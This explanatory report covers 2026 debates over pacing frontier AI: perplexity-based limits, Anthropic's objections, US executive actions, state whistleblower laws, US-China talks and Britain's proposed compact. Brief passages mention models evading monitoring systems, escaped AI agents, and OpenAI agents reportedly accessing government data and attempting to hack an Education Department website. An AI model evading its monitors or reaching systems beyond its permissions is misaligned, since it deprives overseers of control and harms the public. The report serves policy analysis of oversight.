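Small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what models can do. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which prediction score. Anyone setting a limit at 0.70 would have to guess what models could do past it.

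Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. For example, companies might agree to stay above 0.70 until their monitoring systems caught 99% of the bad behaviour that testers had planted.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended this into a general proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

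Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal is therefore better evidence of what they say they want than of what they will do if a competitor refuses.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had also signed the July letter. On 4 December, he published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but had three objections to using loss as a limit.

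He first objects that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model learns through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his examples, which compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on AECI, a capability index.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

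Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss by adjusting how they set up training or format the test. Each company also measures loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves. The third is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

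Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees similar problems. He reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and that nearly all the progress between them came from later training. On that reading, a limit just below GPT-4's perplexity score would have restrained almost none of that progress. He still thinks perplexity is useful as one measure among several. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for many kinds of pacing agreement.

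The two companies' positions are closer than this argument suggests. Pachocki had already proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, and Anthropic wants to add measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's staff surveys tried to estimate this speedup, but it remains hard to measure, and a limit based on it would need better evidence than 16 employees' answers to a multiple-choice question.

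### Continued releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the August pause. Customers used the model so heavily that the company ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. By 18 November, OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also kept releasing models.

These releases are consistent with the July letter, which asked only for the means to slow down, but they are harder to reconcile with the stronger warnings some senior insiders gave in September. Pachocki wrote that no company can safely continue at maximum speed for much longer. If that is right, two pauses of about two weeks each are a small change.

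OpenAI's figures suggest that its progress in pretraining has sped up. Its models' loss fell much more steeply in 2026 than before, and Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances could come as soon as 2027. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

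## How insiders' views have affected laws and diplomacy

As of early December 2026, no government seems to have announced that it is building the tools for slowing AI that employees requested in *Pacing the Frontier*. Governments have taken other steps on AI risk, but something other than the employees' letter probably prompted most of them. Insiders have more clearly influenced whistleblower law, because their complaints about OpenAI's exit agreements gave legislators a specific problem to fix.

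### Federal action before the July letter

The US government began to expand its oversight of frontier models eight weeks before the letter appeared. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It asks companies to let the government assess new models for up to 30 days before release. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* calls this a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as less significant, because it is voluntary and narrower than an earlier version that Trump cancelled.

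Officials soon went further than the order. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. These measures slowed the release of particular models but didn't necessarily slow development, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

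The letter can't have caused any of this, because it came later. Its signatories asked the government to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases" (*Pacing the Frontier*). But insiders had supplied some of the information behind the government's actions. Axios links the June order to the hacking abilities of models such as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had disclosed in April. A company's findings about its own model seem to have influenced the White House more than its employees' opinions about extinction.

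### The administration's response to calls for slower development

The administration does not seem to have replied publicly to the July letter. Ten days after the letter was published, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that officials were working on a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. Many details were confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether the process included anything the employees had requested.

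Officials said much more in September. On the 8th, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead, he added, "nothing else matters" (Axios). His argument is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but the letter had not asked for that. Its signatories also thought that no country could easily slow down by itself, so they wanted an international effort. They also wanted tools that might change China's refusal, which Bessent treated as a fact.

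Two days later, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump worried more about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind.

Company leaders made the next requests. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said that OpenAI would need the government's help with "international coordination". Asked about a slowdown the next day, Trump said "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on "negative forces", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 14 September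 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) presents this as a response to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, so it is evidence of his reaction to the executives' requests, not to the employees' letter.

Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, gave nearly opposite reasons for distrusting the companies. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Vance suspected that the rules would help the companies. In remarks transcribed by Rupar (2026), he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them" and called it "a bit of a trojan horse". Each could be right about different rules. A safety requirement that costs $50 million a year would hardly affect OpenAI but could ruin a start-up, while a long ban on training new models would hurt OpenAI too.

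Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports a third explanation from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Sacks blames the warnings on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he says is well funded and includes some veterans of the Biden administration. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" for the election season. Some of the warnings were coordinated, since nonprofits helped to organise the July letter. But surveys have found similar fears among AI researchers since 2016.

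The administration was less united than Trump's posts suggest. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Atlantic, says that Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were seen as open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government not to interfere. Bessent could support rules for testing models and still oppose a pause.

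Anthropic was also unusually badly placed to convey its employees' views to officials, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut ties with the company after it refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the July letter's first-day signatories, which may have made it easier for officials to dismiss the letter as one company's campaign.

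### The September accord

On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" post, Trump and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the accord includes internal and external reviews of the technology. Trump also issued an executive order on "super intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

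The accord gave company leaders part of what they had requested, since Amodei had already promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence of employees' influence than of leaders' influence. It also resembles a plan by House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had called on 13 September for "one big meeting" with industry leaders. External reviews could become part of a system for pacing AI development, but a reviewer who finds a dangerous model can't slow the whole industry unless companies have agreed in advance on what happens next.

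### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

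Sanders, one of the sponsors, had referred to the employees' proposal as "a pause button" in an August letter telling AI companies to stop immediately. He used their proposal to support his case, but it may not have persuaded him. He was worried about AI well before then, and had publicly discussed its dangers with Geoffrey Hinton in November 2025.

The bill also goes much further than the letter, so a signatory who wanted only the means to slow AI down could reasonably oppose the bill. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That ban is closer to the letter's subject, but it is still a different policy from developing tools that a government might never use.

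Congress did not act quickly on the executives' warnings. Johnson called AI safety a "top priority" but said "we don't need everybody to panic right now". The leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the rest of September.

### SB 1047 and the limits of employee support

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was an earlier test of whether employees can influence a law that their employers oppose. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for severe dangers, adopt safeguards and be able to shut them down. It would also have protected whistleblowers.

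In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies publicly urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the amended version would probably do more good than harm. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

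After the veto, Newsom relied on a group led by academics from Stanford and Berkeley and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation. Its June 2025 report recommended greater transparency, outside assessment of AI models and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used the report to expand his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The report's influence on SB 53 is better documented than that of the employees' letter, though Wiener had included whistleblower protections in the bill before the report came out.

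### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 gives AI company employees some of what the signatories of *A Right to Warn* had requested in 2024.

| Request in 2024 | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No punishment for criticism about risks | Protection for certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to officials or managers |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts | An anonymous internal channel at large developers, with regular reports to directors |
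| Freedom to raise concerns in public | No specific protection |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information when other channels fail | No specific protection |

The law's main advance is that employees can report some dangers even if their company has broken no rule. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

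However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester who finds that a new model can evade its monitoring system and help someone attack a power grid is protected if she tells California's attorney general. An engineer who notices the same problem while training the model might have to rely on weaker general laws. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have been covered, and his public warning about how competition might weaken safeguards in future did not report a specific danger.

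New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no comparable section for AI employees, but the state's general labour law already protects workers in any job who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or public body. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so the state should learn about them without relying on a whistleblower.

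Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check claims that the public currently cannot verify, such as Coxon's claim that competition leads companies to skip safety steps. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, too soon for *Pacing the Frontier* to have influenced it much.

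At the federal level, insiders' complaints are more clearly connected to a bill. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's confidentiality agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley questioned OpenAI about them. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, saying that too many people in AI felt unable to speak up. Legislators may find it easier to support whistleblower protection than pacing AI development, because they can agree that they want to hear about dangers without deciding how dangerous AI is.

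### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. When Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. He gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control".

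Bessent reported a more specific agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The employees had asked the US government to support international work, and the dialogue could become a place for it. But none of these reported commitments is about the speed of AI development. A promise that a person will approve every missile strike would not stop a company from automating its research. The incident channel is more relevant, because two governments that warn each other about escaped AI agents might learn to trust each other's reports. An agreement to slow down would require much more,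 such as a way to verify how many chips each side uses to train new models.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that people must always control AI. He warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI could be close to improving itself without human direction, which had been the employees' main concern in July. Britain plans to seek agreement on the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

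Burnham's wording is poor evidence that he was responding to insiders. Altman and Greg Brockman published their essay on keeping people in control the same day, but China had used almost the same language after the Shenzhen talks. Many governments and companies can accept the phrase "human control" because it doesn't specify what people would have to do to stay in control.

The table compares the main measures with what pacing would require.

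| Measure | What it offers | What pacing would also require |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary tests before release | Checks on models used only inside companies |
| September accord | Internal and external reviews | An agreed response to a dangerous result |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and an incident channel | A way to inspect each other's AI development |
| Shenzhen talks | Reported support for joint guardrails | Written limits |
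| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | A measure of AI progress and a way to limit it |

The compact comes closest to the request because it is international and includes independent checks. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 negotiations fail or produce only general principles, Britain could end 2027 with neither a detailed international agreement nor its own AI law.

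### Other explanations for the change in policy

The attack on Hugging Face probably influenced officials more than the letter did, because it was a concrete example of the danger. ABC News reports that a series of hacks had made AI controversial. The government also had reason to worry about its own computers. The site that published Robles reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

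The new public measures also look more like a response to incidents than to the letter. Most of those introduced since July have companies test models, admit outside reviewers or report problems quickly, which is what a government frightened by an incident would want. If governments were following the letter, they would be paying for research into verification or planning how several countries could slow down together, though officials may be doing such work in secret.

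Attacks by criminals using AI are a less likely cause of the September decisions. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports a marked rise in such attacks since September, so most came too late to explain the accord. They may have influenced Burnham's proposal at the end of November. Fear of such attacks had already influenced the June order, which was meant to strengthen defences against new models' hacking abilities.

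Public opinion gave politicians another reason to act. Almost two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and voters in both parties were angry about data centres' effects on farmland, water and electricity bills. Former president Barack Obama told Democrats to campaign on a plan for AI safety, on protecting children and on jobs. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections.

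Democrats won both houses of Congress, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI did not decide many votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The issue could still have affected policy before the election, because politicians act on what they fear voters will do.

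Insiders may still have contributed to all of these causes. Voters heard about Coxon's warning, and AI companies disclosed some of the incidents themselves. Insiders could have influenced officials through news coverage and public opinion even if no official read the letter. That would also explain why so few statements link insiders to particular policies. Records of officials' private meetings would be a better test of insiders' influence than the dates of public announcements.

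In mid-September, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident. Within two weeks, the United States and China had agreed to talk, though talks fall well short of a joint slowdown.

### Whether governments should give insiders special weight

The best reason to listen to insiders is that they know things governments don't. The June order asks companies to share models before release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without triggering a test. If that model were doing most of the company's AI research, its employees might be the only people who could tell officials. If officials waited for published evidence, the model might already have helped build its successor by the time they saw it.

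O'Donovan and colleagues worry that governments already hear too much from a few people. They argue that technology leaders and prominent scientists have "discursive power", the ability to shape what everyone else debates. This can sideline other researchers and discourage the public from taking part. In their worldwide survey, a majority of AI researchers thought the technology industry had too large a role in setting research priorities. Slightly more researchers named concentration of power as their greatest worry (3.9%) than existential risk (3.4%).

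The July letter partly addresses this criticism, because it came from more than a thousand employees instead of a few famous executives. But they all worked in one industry, and most worked for three companies. People whose jobs AI may replace, or who live beside a new data centre, have a direct interest in how fast AI develops, and they know things about its effects that an engineer at OpenAI may not.

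Giving the public more influence might not weaken the case for slowing AI, because Americans are more united on the speed of development than researchers were in 2023. But it would probably change the purpose of the rules. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public, such as disinformation and the use of people's data without consent. A government could do that and still prepare for an AI system that escapes control, although the same officials would have to divide their time between the two tasks.

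Vance's suspicion that companies want to shape their own rules has some support, including a precedent from the tobacco industry. In 2009, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law to regulate tobacco, and smaller rivals complained that the law's advertising limits would protect the market leader. AI companies' lobbying also doesn't always match their public statements. According to Axios, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

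This objection applies more strongly to letting companies write the rules than to hearing from their employees. People who supported SB 1047 while working at OpenAI, Google or Meta had little to gain from disagreeing with their managers. Their testimony deserves more weight than a company's support for a rule that would cost its competitors more.

Insiders are most useful to a government as witnesses. If an employee reports that a model evaded its monitors last week, an inspector can check. But the employee's view on whether the country should accept a 5% risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress deserves no more weight than a nurse's or a farmer's, because that is a judgement about what risks a society should take. Two-thirds of the AI researchers in the University College London survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their real-world impacts,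 which is different from asking to decide alone which impacts are acceptable.

Governments would depend less on insiders if they had their own experts with access to unreleased models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards could do some of this work. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If companies or the public think that politicians influence the centre's findings, a warning from an AI company's employee may again be the most credible evidence.
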